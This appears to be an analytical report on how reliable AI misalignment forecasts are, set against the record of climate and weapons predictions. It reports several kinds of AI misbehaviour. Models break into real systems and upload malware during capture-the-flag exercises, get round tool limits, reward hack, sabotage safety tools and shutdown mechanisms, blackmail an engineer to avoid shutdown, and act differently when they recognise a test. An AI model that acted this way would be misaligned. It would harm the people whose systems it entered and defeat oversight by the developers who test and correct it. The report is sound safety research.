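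Some experts judge their own uncertainty well. Hammitt and Shlyakhter cite weather forecasters, whose stated probabilities closely match what happens and who learn the results of their many similar forecasts almost at once. Doctors estimating patients' chances of survival also did reasonably well. People answering quiz questions, who get little such practice, do much worse. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) discusses an experiment by Alpert and Raiffa in which about twice as many true answers fell outside people's 50 percent ranges as inside them. People who use simulations of the distant climate or of ageing warheads get even less feedback than people taking a quiz, although the physics behind the simulations is far better than a guess.

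### Which way the errors go

If predictions usually missed in the same direction, their users could shift the range as well as widen it. Brysse and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists lean toward less alarming estimates because their profession values restraint and they fear accusations of exaggeration. The slow ice loss in the Arctic simulations of 2007 fits their argument.

The high-sensitivity CMIP6 models don't yet count for or against Brysse and colleagues' argument that scientists are too cautious. If the models erred, they predicted too much warming, which seems to contradict the argument. But the argument is about scientists' judgment, and a model's sensitivity is the output of a program. The relevant judgment is the IPCC's decision in 2021 to give these models less weight, and whether that was too cautious depends on the true sensitivity, which is still uncertain.

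Errors in the defined sets don't lean clearly in either direction. Of the seven temperature projections that failed as published, four were too warm and three too cool, and Hausfather and colleagues found no evidence of a systematic bias. However, seven cases are too few to reveal a moderate bias, since a split of six to one or worse would occur one time in eight even if errors were equally likely in either direction. Shlyakhter's larger set of energy forecasts also had roughly symmetric errors. Brysse and colleagues may be right about particular quantities, such as ice, but their examples are also a selection and don't justify shifting every climate prediction upwards.

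### The rates that the evidence allows

| Kind of prediction | What counts as a miss | Share that missed |
|---|---|---|
| Global temperature, given the actual forcing (Hausfather and colleagues) | Outside a 95% interval | 18% (interval 4 to 43%, or wider if correlated) |
| Global temperature as published (Hausfather and colleagues) | Outside a 95% interval | 41% (interval 18 to 67%, or wider if correlated) |
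| Groundwater models (*The conceptualization model problem*) | New data overturned the concept | 20 to 30% |
| Physical measurements (Shlyakhter) | More than two standard errors away | 15 to 30% |
| The same measurements (Shlyakhter) | More than four standard errors away | About 5% |
| Population and energy (Hammitt and Shlyakhter) | More than two standard deviations away | Almost 50% |

The rows count different things, so their agreement around 20 percent doesn't establish a general surprise rate. A stricter definition also changes the rate considerably. The clearest example is the measurements, where the rate falls from between 15 and 30 percent to about 5 percent when only errors of more than four standard errors count. This report's definition of a surprise is closer to the stricter one.

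This evidence is compatible with a surprise rate of about 5 to 40 percent when scientists use well-tested physics to predict a physical quantity moderately far outside the conditions they have checked. The rate is more likely to be in the lower half of that span if users had a realistic uncertainty range to begin with. When the prediction also depends on what people will do, as with emissions or energy use, about half of outcomes may fall outside the stated range. For repeated forecasts with quick feedback, such as tomorrow's temperature, the surprise rate should be close to the one the forecasters state.

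None of these figures covers the first full trial of a complex system. The 2010 ignition forecast is a single case, and it missed, which is compatible with any surprise rate above 2.5 percent. Estimating a usable rate would require a list of comparable first trials, chosen without regard to their outcomes. Even if the cases were independent, it would take about 70 to estimate a rate near 25 percent to within 10 percentage points either way.

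## Misalignment predictions compared with what AI systems later did

Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 old projections of global temperature against later measurements. AI misalignment has no comparable record, because researchers have seldom published a numerical prediction and then checked it. OpenAI came closest when it forecast how often a new model would misbehave and then measured how often it did. In most other cases, researchers predicted a kind of behaviour without saying how common it would be, or recreated a situation in a test after something had gone wrong.

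### Replaying old conversations with a new model

AI companies usually test a model before release with prompts that they wrote themselves or picked as likely to cause trouble. These tests can show how a model behaves under pressure, but not how often it will misbehave with ordinary users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried a more direct method at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying information, cut each one off just after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another AI model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. The share of bad replies was the forecast, which the team checked after release by running the same grader on the new model's real conversations.

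The most careful test was of GPT-5.4. The team fixed its forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although it had updated its method after the model's release. It also applied the method to earlier models in hindsight. Across 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rate.

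The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, and a forecaster who knew only which ones were common would also get a high correlation. A harder test is to beat the naive forecast that every rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replays came closer to the actual rate than the naive forecast did in 11 of the 20 categories, and their average score was no better than the naive forecast's.

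The replays did better where behaviour had changed, beating the naive forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. A result at least this good would happen by chance about one time in nine. Nobody knows before a release which categories will change, so users can't limit their reliance on the forecasts to those categories.

Williams and colleagues also compared the replays with a set of difficult prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. For banned content whose rate changed by that much, the replays correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7, about what guessing would achieve. This is good evidence that a representative test predicts ordinary behaviour better than a deliberately harsh one.

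### One forecast that was 21 times too low

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The users' messages and the model were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from how the team generated the replies. That difference accounted for most of the largest errors. The team suspected its replay software, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT and which it has since changed. Without that mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

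An error of a factor of 21 is far larger than the method's usual error of a factor of two to five. But each forecast gave only a single rate, and the usual error was calculated partly from the same releases, so users had no range to rely on beforehand. This makes it hard to say whether the miss meets the definition of a surprise. Williams and colleagues accepted that errors of this size limit how far anyone should trust the method in its current form.

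They also predicted that GPT-5.4's ChatGPT conversations would show no new kind of misalignment at or above a rate of about 3 in 100,000, and an audit of the real conversations found none. In hindsight, the same kind of audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it. These results are encouraging, but an automated audit could miss the same behaviour both before and after a release, and the team would then wrongly record a success.

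The 20 categories provide much less evidence than 20 independent tests would. They all concern one model from one company and share the software that caused the largest errors. If the correlation between them were 0.3, the illustrative figure used earlier, they would provide about as much information as three independent forecasts. The data excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

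Predictions were less accurate when the test conversations were less like the ones being predicted. Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat, up from 1.75 with the private conversations. The WildChat replays still correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

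Coding agents are harder to replay because they change files and use outside services, and letting an unreleased model do this with real files and services could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used another AI model to imitate the services' responses. With access to the original files and records of past responses, the imitation became realistic enough that an AI judge picked it over the real record 49.5 percent of the time, up from 11.6 percent. Replays of GPT-5.4 then gave rates similar to those in its real use by OpenAI staff. This shows that the imitation works for a model whose behaviour the team already knew, but the forecasts made with it for the next model, GPT-5.5, are a harder test.

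### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

Replays provide little information about very rare events. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a test of 1 million has about a 10 percent chance of including one. A service that handles a billion conversations would have about 100 such failures on average.

Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to get around this by estimating each prompt's chance of producing the harmful behaviour, even if the behaviour never appeared in the test. They then used the riskiest prompts to forecast the risk from a much larger number of prompts. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one in a million chance of producing the behaviour, the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 100,000 chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of a million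 prompts will have a one in 100 chance.

Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could hold for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. This is one of the clearer successes, but the model stayed the same and the additional prompts resembled the first ones. A new model with new abilities might fail on requests the old prompts didn't include. Williams and colleagues gave the same warning about replaying old conversations.

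### When a model recognises a test

All these predictions assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test, which may lead it to behave differently. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways for GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how it would be graded or overseen.

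| | Real conversations | Replays | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy classified it as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning included metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

The scheming tests check whether a model will covertly pursue its own aims. GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all of them as tests when asked, but it mentioned being in an alignment test much less often when nobody asked. Ordinary mathematics and coding tests were just as easy to recognise, often because of their format, so recognition alone doesn't show that a model changed its behaviour.

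Models' awareness that they are being tested can also grow during training. A talk called *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a large OpenAI training run in which awareness rose from 2 percent early in the run to 20.6 percent late in it. Some of the training meant to improve alignment at least doubled awareness in o3, another OpenAI model. According to Longterm Wiki, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected tests 58 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.1. Researchers measured awareness differently in these cases, so the percentages do not form a single trend.

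Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested give better evidence that this awareness affects its behaviour. Longterm Wiki describes one in which researchers altered a model's internal activity so that it less often remarked that it was being tested. The rate of these remarks fell from about 80 percent to between 0 and 40 percent, and misaligned behaviour rose from zero to between 1 and 9 percent. The alteration might have affected the model in other ways, but the result suggests that the original test made it look safer than it was. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, also concluded that awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests.

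### Break-ins that Anthropic's audits did not anticipate

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. All four happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to retrieve data hidden on a practice network. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public repository from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

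Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first thought this explained the model's behavior, then tested that explanation by rerunning the model from points in the incident with altered evidence. The model behaved almost the same when the evidence that the systems were real was clearer, and it stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue with the task.

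Earlier tests had given some warning. Anthropic had described milder forms of both the biased reasoning and the recklessness in the reports it publishes with new models. It had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on a set of tasks that included impossible ones, where the only way to earn a reward was to accept failure. The version without this practice scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and staff found that version more useful. Anthropic released it and later called removing the exercises a mistake. In a follow-up experiment, a version trained with more of these exercises showed less biased reasoning.

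The audits had therefore revealed the kind of misbehaviour but not how severe it could become. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The incidents are strong evidence that a reassuring audit can miss serious behaviour in a situation the auditors did not think of. They do not meet the earlier definition of a surprise, however, because nobody had predicted a definite rate or limit that they exceeded.

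These incidents are difficult to turn into a rate because the right denominator is unclear. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found seven runs that belonged to the four incidents, but a first scan found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of the transcripts. The denominator is clearer in a separate case, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent, affecting real people and organisations. That rate applies to a cyberattack exercise without the usual safeguards, conditions that ordinary users would rarely create.

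Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. The test reproduced the behaviour only after it had occurred, so it was a hindcast. An automated auditor was also trying to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed exercise.

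In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly reasoned that the systems or people it was dealing with were fake. Recognising the simulation seems to have made harmful actions more likely here, whereas in the earlier experiment the model behaved better when it noticed the test. Evaluation awareness can therefore bias a test in either direction, so researchers cannot correct for it by assuming that it always improves behaviour.

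### Smaller actions on real websites

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour, with minimal effects outside the company. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and accessed data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

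Earlier monitoring had found similar behaviour. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, reports that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of its outputs, which could still mean up to 10,000 cases in 100 million. The October actions should not have astonished anyone who had read this figure. But it measured one model's past behaviour and did not predict which restrictions later models would circumvent or what harm would follow, so the October actions did not confirm a forecast.

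### From constructed models to realistic training

Anthropic could not establish why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. It suspected that reward hacking was the main reason some of its models tried to leave their test environments more often than others. Earlier research on constructed models had suggested that this kind of cheating could lead to wider misbehaviour.

Researchers had built the misbehaviour into early model organisms, such as the "sleeper agents" of 2024. But according to Longterm Wiki, when Betley and colleagues trained models on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, the models unexpectedly began to behave badly in unrelated situations, about 20 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 50 percent for GPT-4.1. This raised the possibility that a model that learned to cheat during ordinary training might also become misaligned more broadly.

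Anthropic tested this prediction in a November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* describes how an experimental model trained on coding tasks from Claude's real development began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. This confirmed the general prediction in a more realistic setting, but one that was still partly artificial, because the researchers had told the model about ways to cheat and chosen tasks on which cheating worked. The study therefore showed that ordinary training tasks can produce broad misalignment, but not how often they do so without these interventions.

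After standard safety training, the model in the same study behaved well in tests that resembled ordinary chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A prediction based on the chat tests that it would be safe in both settings would have been wrong.

Anthropic later found another link between cheating and serious misbehaviour. It built a simplified simulation of an attack on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data, based on an incident involving OpenAI. None of the eight ordinary Claude models it tested carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38 percent of runs. This supports the idea that reward hacking raises the risk of such attacks, but it doesn't show what caused the original incident, which involved a different company's training.

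### Training that improves the test score

A test can also become a poor stand-in for real use once developers start training models to pass it. In 2025, Anthropic gave models from several companies fictional dilemmas in which they could achieve a goal only by doing harm, and many models chose harm. In one scenario, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 percent of tests, according to the Jerusalem Post. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such cases in real use. The lack of known cases does not refute the study, which deliberately closed off ethical options and did not estimate how often real users would create such a dilemma.

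*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated how to remove the behaviour. Training older Claude models on cases that resembled the test improved their scores on it but not their results in separate audits, so the higher scores were a poor predictor of how the models would behave elsewhere. Another method, training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, reduced the model's own misbehaviour in the test to about zero, even though the training looked quite different from the test.

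Claude models have not attempted blackmail in these tests since Claude Haiku 4.5, according to The Jerusalem Post. But Claude Opus 4.7, one of the later models, attacked a real company in one of the four cybersecurity incidents. It recognised that the company was real but assumed, without checking, that the exercise allowed the attack. A perfect score on the blackmail test did not guarantee that a model would avoid reckless behaviour in a different task. A newer Anthropic study covers a wider range of simulated jobs and has found models altering records and hiding changes to code.

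Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, sees a similar problem across the industry. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful models might try to undermine human control. Companies report alignment scores, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made the models safer or taught them to do well on the tests.

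### Whether the methods would detect a higher risk

Companies already rely on such evidence when they judge the risk of catastrophe. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe misalignment that broadly affects their behaviour and that nobody has noticed. Its argument draws on its alignment tests, deliberately adversarial training and experience with earlier models. Anthropic lists several limitations, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes and that models' tendencies may change suddenly as the models grow.

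METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could veto the review but removed nothing from it. METR worked only from the company's internal version of the report and did not test the models itself for the review, so it was judging Anthropic's account of its evidence.

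If METR is right, the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the tests work, because models unable to cause a catastrophe would not have caused one even if they were misaligned.

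## The argument from climate and weapons misses to misalignment predictions

Predictions of AI misalignment have almost no track record, so one way to judge them is by the record of other fields. Climate scientists and weapons designers had better theories and more data than AI researchers have, and some of their trusted predictions still failed badly.

Several writers on AI have drawn part of this comparison. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), a talk on the risks of superintelligent AI, opens with Castle Bravo as a case in which outstanding scientists missed a danger "latent in nature". *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* (If Anyone Builds It), an online supplement to a book about those risks, contrasts AI with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started under a Chicago sports stand in 1942. Fermi announced in advance which movement of the control rod would make the reaction keep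 growing. He let it grow about 16,000-fold over 28 minutes, as he expected, and then shut it down. The supplement cites Castle Bravo as a reminder that even Fermi could have been wrong, and adds that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well as he understood chain reactions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people estimating AI risks should combine several models, as climate scientists do.

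None of them infers a failure rate for AI predictions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) defends comparisons between AI and nuclear technology partly because many of them don't depend on the two being alike, but carrying a failure rate from one field to another requires that likeness. None of these writers makes the argument reconstructed below or the comparisons with particular climate and weapons cases that follow.

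1. Researchers predict misalignment from stand-ins that they have checked mostly against other stand-ins.
2. Fields with stronger theory and more data still met surprises at a material rate.
3. AI stand-ins are no better placed than the simulations in those fields were.
4. So we should expect misalignment predictions to fail at least as often.

### Tests checked against other tests

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) shows what validation often looks like in this field. The researchers measured misalignment with multiple-choice questions, which they checked on GPT-5.2. It gave misaligned answers less than 1 percent of the time when told to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and 99 percent of the time when told to pick whatever a misaligned AI would choose. Models also scored worse on the questions after the researchers trained them on narrow examples of harmful behaviour.

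The questions can evidently distinguish a model playing a misaligned AI from one that isn't. But GPT-5.2 was following instructions both times, so the check reveals little about whether a model that scores well will behave well when doing real work. Livermore's rehearsal for the ignition campaign had the same limitation, since it could reveal only errors that somebody had put into the simulation.

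Even basic measurements in misalignment research can be unstable. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same set of model responses repeatedly, changing the AI model that judged them and the rule for borderline scores. The share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent.

The premise is only mostly true, because OpenAI did compare its replay forecasts with real conversations. It largely holds for model organisms. Researchers usually test a detection method on one organism and then on another. They seldom test it on a deployed system that became misaligned by itself, because they have few confirmed examples.

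### What the older fields' record contributes

The climate and weapons record contains surprises, but their rate is poorly known. For predictions moderately far outside tested conditions, the evidence is consistent with a rate anywhere from about 5 to 40 percent. Any argument about AI misalignment that uses this rate is subject to the same uncertainty.

Broad predictions also did much better than narrow ones. Most old temperature projections correctly predicted how much the world would warm for a given increase in forcing, and the first tests of new weapon designs usually went as planned. The worst failures concerned a particular device under particular conditions, such as the W80 in the cold or NIF's first capsules. Misalignment predictions also range from broad to narrow. Later experiments have supported the broad prediction that rewarding a model for cheating can lead to wider misbehaviour.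 We should expect narrow predictions, such as that a particular model will sabotage its task in 2 percent of runs, to be wrong more often.

Castle Bravo is also a selected example. Nielsen points out that in 1946 physicists investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and correctly concluded that it would not. The stakes were far higher than in predicting Bravo's yield, but this prediction appears less often in arguments about the limits of expertise, presumably because no disaster followed.

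Many warnings and reassurances about misalignment also don't include a range, so there is no definite standard by which they can fail. Until the people making them say which outcomes would count against these predictions, "at least as often" has no clear meaning.

### Theory, data and second chances

AI researchers do lack a theory comparable to those of the older fields. No accepted equations describe how an AI model's training determines its behaviour. By contrast, a flagship American climate model is based on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, according to Quanta Magazine. Those equations still hold in a warmer world. They leave some uncertainty, and the treatment of clouds accounts for more than half of the variation between climate models' predictions, but climate scientists at least know which part of their models to distrust.

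Jackson and colleagues make a related point about safety engineering. Since a landmark 1975 study of nuclear reactors, engineers have broken a possible disaster into component failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the probabilities. This works when they can list the ways a system might fail, but no such list exists for a general-purpose AI system, because people use it for almost anything.

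Observing an AI system more closely may not make up for the missing theory. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that two internal models can both fit everything an observer has seen of an AI and still lead to different decisions in new circumstances. Suppose an AI agent always asks permission before deleting a file. It might do so to protect the user's work, or because its training penalised agents that did not ask. As long as the penalty seems to apply, both motives produce the same behaviour, so more observations will not distinguish them. Observers can sometimes still rule out dangerous decisions without knowing exactly what the AI will do, but only if they make assumptions about how its internal model relates to the behaviour they have seen.

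AI models also change more quickly than the climate or a warhead. A company may replace its model within months, and the new one may have abilities that the old tests did not cover. Some AI models can also detect a test and act differently because of it, which neither the atmosphere nor a bomb can do.

However, AI researchers have two advantages over climate and weapons scientists. People use deployed systems every day, so a company can within weeks compare a forecast with what happened. Each new model also provides another trial. NIF's scientists learned to forecast ignition by firing repeated shots and studying the shortfalls, and AI companies can do much the same with successive releases.

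These trials help most with behaviour that is fairly common and easy to see, and less with misbehaviour that a model conceals or a catastrophe that leaves no second chance. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* contrasts AI safety with car safety. Engineers can usually test a car design, discard it if it does badly and trust it if it does well, but a good test result for an AI may be misleading.

A partial solution, suggested in *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), is to check whether the method used to estimate the risk of a rare disaster correctly predicts smaller, more common ones. Someone estimating the chance that an AI agent will seriously sabotage its developer could first forecast how often agents will get round minor restrictions. If that forecast is wrong by a factor of 50, the sabotage estimate deserves little trust. If it is right, the estimate gains some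 support, provided that minor and serious misbehaviour have the same causes. That condition would fail for a model that behaved well until it could get away with something serious.

The claim that AI stand-ins are no better placed is wrong for common, visible behaviour, where researchers could eventually get feedback almost as good as weather forecasters get. It is probably right for hidden behaviour and for behaviour that requires abilities no current model has. The conclusion that predictions will fail at least as often is reasonable only in those cases. Even there, it rests on a judgement that the AI problem is harder, because the surprise rates from physics all come from systems that can't respond to being studied.

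### The proposal for model organisms

How much this matters for model organisms depends on what researchers use them to show. Hubinger and colleagues (2023) proposed the method at Anthropic in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* because they had almost no strong empirical evidence for the failures that worried them most. These included a model that behaves well in training so that developers will deploy it, then pursues a different aim. A model that was good at this would evade detection, so they wanted to start with deception they knew about because they had created it.

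In one of their suggested experiments, researchers give a model a secret instruction to tell users that it hates them. They then train it to be helpful and harmless, and label every training conversation as training. The model can reason in a private scratchpad that does not affect its reward. After training, the researchers change the label to deployment. If the model then tells users that it hates them, its hidden aim has survived training that rewarded the opposite behaviour.

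In this experiment the researchers supply both the aim and the cue, which Hubinger and colleagues call "spoonfeeding". They planned to reduce the help step by step and described four degrees of realism:

- The model can show the behaviour if researchers explicitly train or prompt it to.
- The behaviour appears by itself, but in a setting that makes it unusually likely.
- It appears in training much like what companies normally use.
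- It appears even when developers train the model not to do it.

They wrote that the least realistic organisms show only that the behaviour is possible, while the most realistic ones are evidence about how likely it is. A third use, testing whether a remedy works, falls between these two. Each use is prone to different errors.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Errors that threaten it |
|---|---|---|
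| The behaviour is possible | One well-measured case | Faulty measurement, or a simpler explanation |
| A remedy works | Success on organisms made in several ways | A difference between the organism and the natural case, as with weapons tested only at normal temperatures |
| The behaviour will arise at a certain rate | Realistic training and a realistic mix of uses | All of the above, and wrong assumptions about use, as with future emissions in climate projections |

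### Whether a behaviour is possible

Failures of extrapolation hardly affect a claim that something can happen. If one model deceives its overseers in an experiment, deception is possible, whatever other models do later. The danger for such a claim is that researchers have misunderstood what they saw.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, compares studies of AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers lived with their animals, collected impressive anecdotes and rarely asked what results chance would produce. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had himself hoped to teach an ape to sign, recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and its trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs, and that Nim's longest "sentence"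 was a 16-sign plea for an orange. Summerfield and colleagues think research on AI scheming has relied too much on anecdotes and too little on control experiments, though they do not dismiss the possibility of scheming.

Gupta and colleagues describe a case in which this criticism applies. In one study, models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, which looked like self-preservation. Other researchers later found that much of the behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task. The study was still evidence that models can prevent their own shutdown, but the self-preservation explanation no longer held, and a prediction that depended on it would have lost its support.

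### Whether a remedy works

Hubinger and colleagues themselves raised the main objection to testing remedies on model organisms. Researchers may induce misalignment in a different way from how it would arise in practice, so a remedy that works on the organism might fail on a model that became misaligned without being made to. They proposed making organisms by many different methods and working out why each became misaligned, hoping that lessons common to all of them would also apply to such models.

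In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They used seven methods to give small language models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines when a conversation turned to the military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to discover the quirks with four techniques that examine a model's internal activity.

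The results depended heavily on how they had made the organism. When they built the quirk into a late stage of the model's original training, which is the more realistic method, the techniques often found it less easily than when they added it afterwards, as is usual. A detection tool tested only on the usual kind of organism could therefore look more reliable than it is. These were very small models with trivial quirks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large ones, but the experiment shows that success on one organism is weak evidence about another.

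Attempts to fix misalignment can even make it worse. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes two misaligned models trained from the same base model, one on insecure code and the other on bad medical advice. The researchers identified a pattern of internal activity associated with misalignment in the code model. Removing that pattern from the medical model made it more misaligned, although removing the medical model's own pattern made it less so. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that training a model to behave more consistently can also entrench its misalignment.

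These failures resemble the W80's, which partial experiments in the cold had not revealed. AI researchers have an advantage because they can easily make another model organism and see whether the remedy still works. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also proposes criteria for judging whether an organism is realistic, including whether its internal activity looks natural. These criteria should help, but somebody still has to show that organisms that meet them predict what happens in deployed systems.

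We often learn more when a remedy fails than when it succeeds. If a safety method can't remove deception that researchers planted, it isn't a reliable cure for deception, and we can conclude this without extrapolating.

### How often a behaviour will arise

A rate is the hardest thing to learn from a model organism. Suppose an organism sabotages its work in 40 percent of tests that give it a good opportunity. To predict sabotage in deployment, someone must also know how often such opportunities occur and how likely it is that a deployed model has the tendency at all. If an opportunity arises in one conversation in 100,000, and there is a 5 percent chance that the model has the tendency, the expected rate is

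0.40 × 0.00001 × 0.05 = 0.0000002

or one case in 5 million conversations. The organism supplies only the first number. If the other two are each too low by a factor of ten, the true figure is one in 50,000, even if the experiment was flawless.

Similarly, Jackson and colleagues consider AI evaluations in general useful for showing that a capability exists, but not for estimating how likely or harmful its use would be. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish a model's capability (what it can do) from its propensity (what it tends to do without being told).

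Hubinger and colleagues hoped to learn something about propensity by measuring how much spoonfeeding a behaviour needed. Two commenters on the proposal doubted this would work. One wrote that experiments with any spoonfeeding "aren't very informative". The other thought they would show what a model could do but give very little indication of what it "wants" to do. The reply was that if researchers have to push a model hard before it learns a bad policy, the model was probably unlikely to learn it by itself.

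The reply is reasonable when researchers push in much the same way as ordinary training does, only harder, but it fails if ordinary training can produce the behaviour by another route. The proposal also claims that difficulty in creating organisms would be evidence that alignment is easier than expected. This claim has a similar weakness, because the researchers might not have found the right method. Hubinger and colleagues also acknowledged that a sufficiently deceptive model might avoid being turned into an organism, though they thought this would be hard.

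### A risk estimate that may itself be wrong

Ord and colleagues provide a way to include the possibility of a mistaken stand-in in a risk estimate. They observe that a calculated probability of disaster holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. The full risk has two parts:

total risk = (chance the reasoning is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

Suppose tests on a stand-in imply a 1 percent risk that a deployed model will cause serious harm, but there is a 20 percent chance that the stand-in is invalid, in which case the risk is 10 percent. The total risk is then 0.8 × 1 percent plus 0.2 × 10 percent, or 2.8 percent, most of which comes from the possibility that the stand-in is invalid. The inputs here and in the table are invented for illustration.

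| Risk implied by the stand-in | Chance it is invalid | Risk if it is invalid | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 10% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 1.45% |
| 1% | 40% | 10% | 4.6% |
| 0.001% | 20% | 10% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.82% |
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 26% |

In the fourth row, the stand-in implies a risk a thousand times smaller than in the first, but the total falls only from 2.8 to 2.0 percent. Once the implied risk is small, more tests on the same stand-in achieve very little, and checking whether the stand-in is valid is more useful. Ord and colleagues stress that the correction matters most for very low estimates.

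The record of other fields can inform only one of the three inputs, the chance that the stand-in is invalid. Even that estimate is rough, because a surprise rate counts only wrong predictions and omits flawed reasoning that gave the right answer by luck. Ord and colleagues estimate this input in other ways. For example, if a safety argument has 30 steps and each has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument has about a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed.

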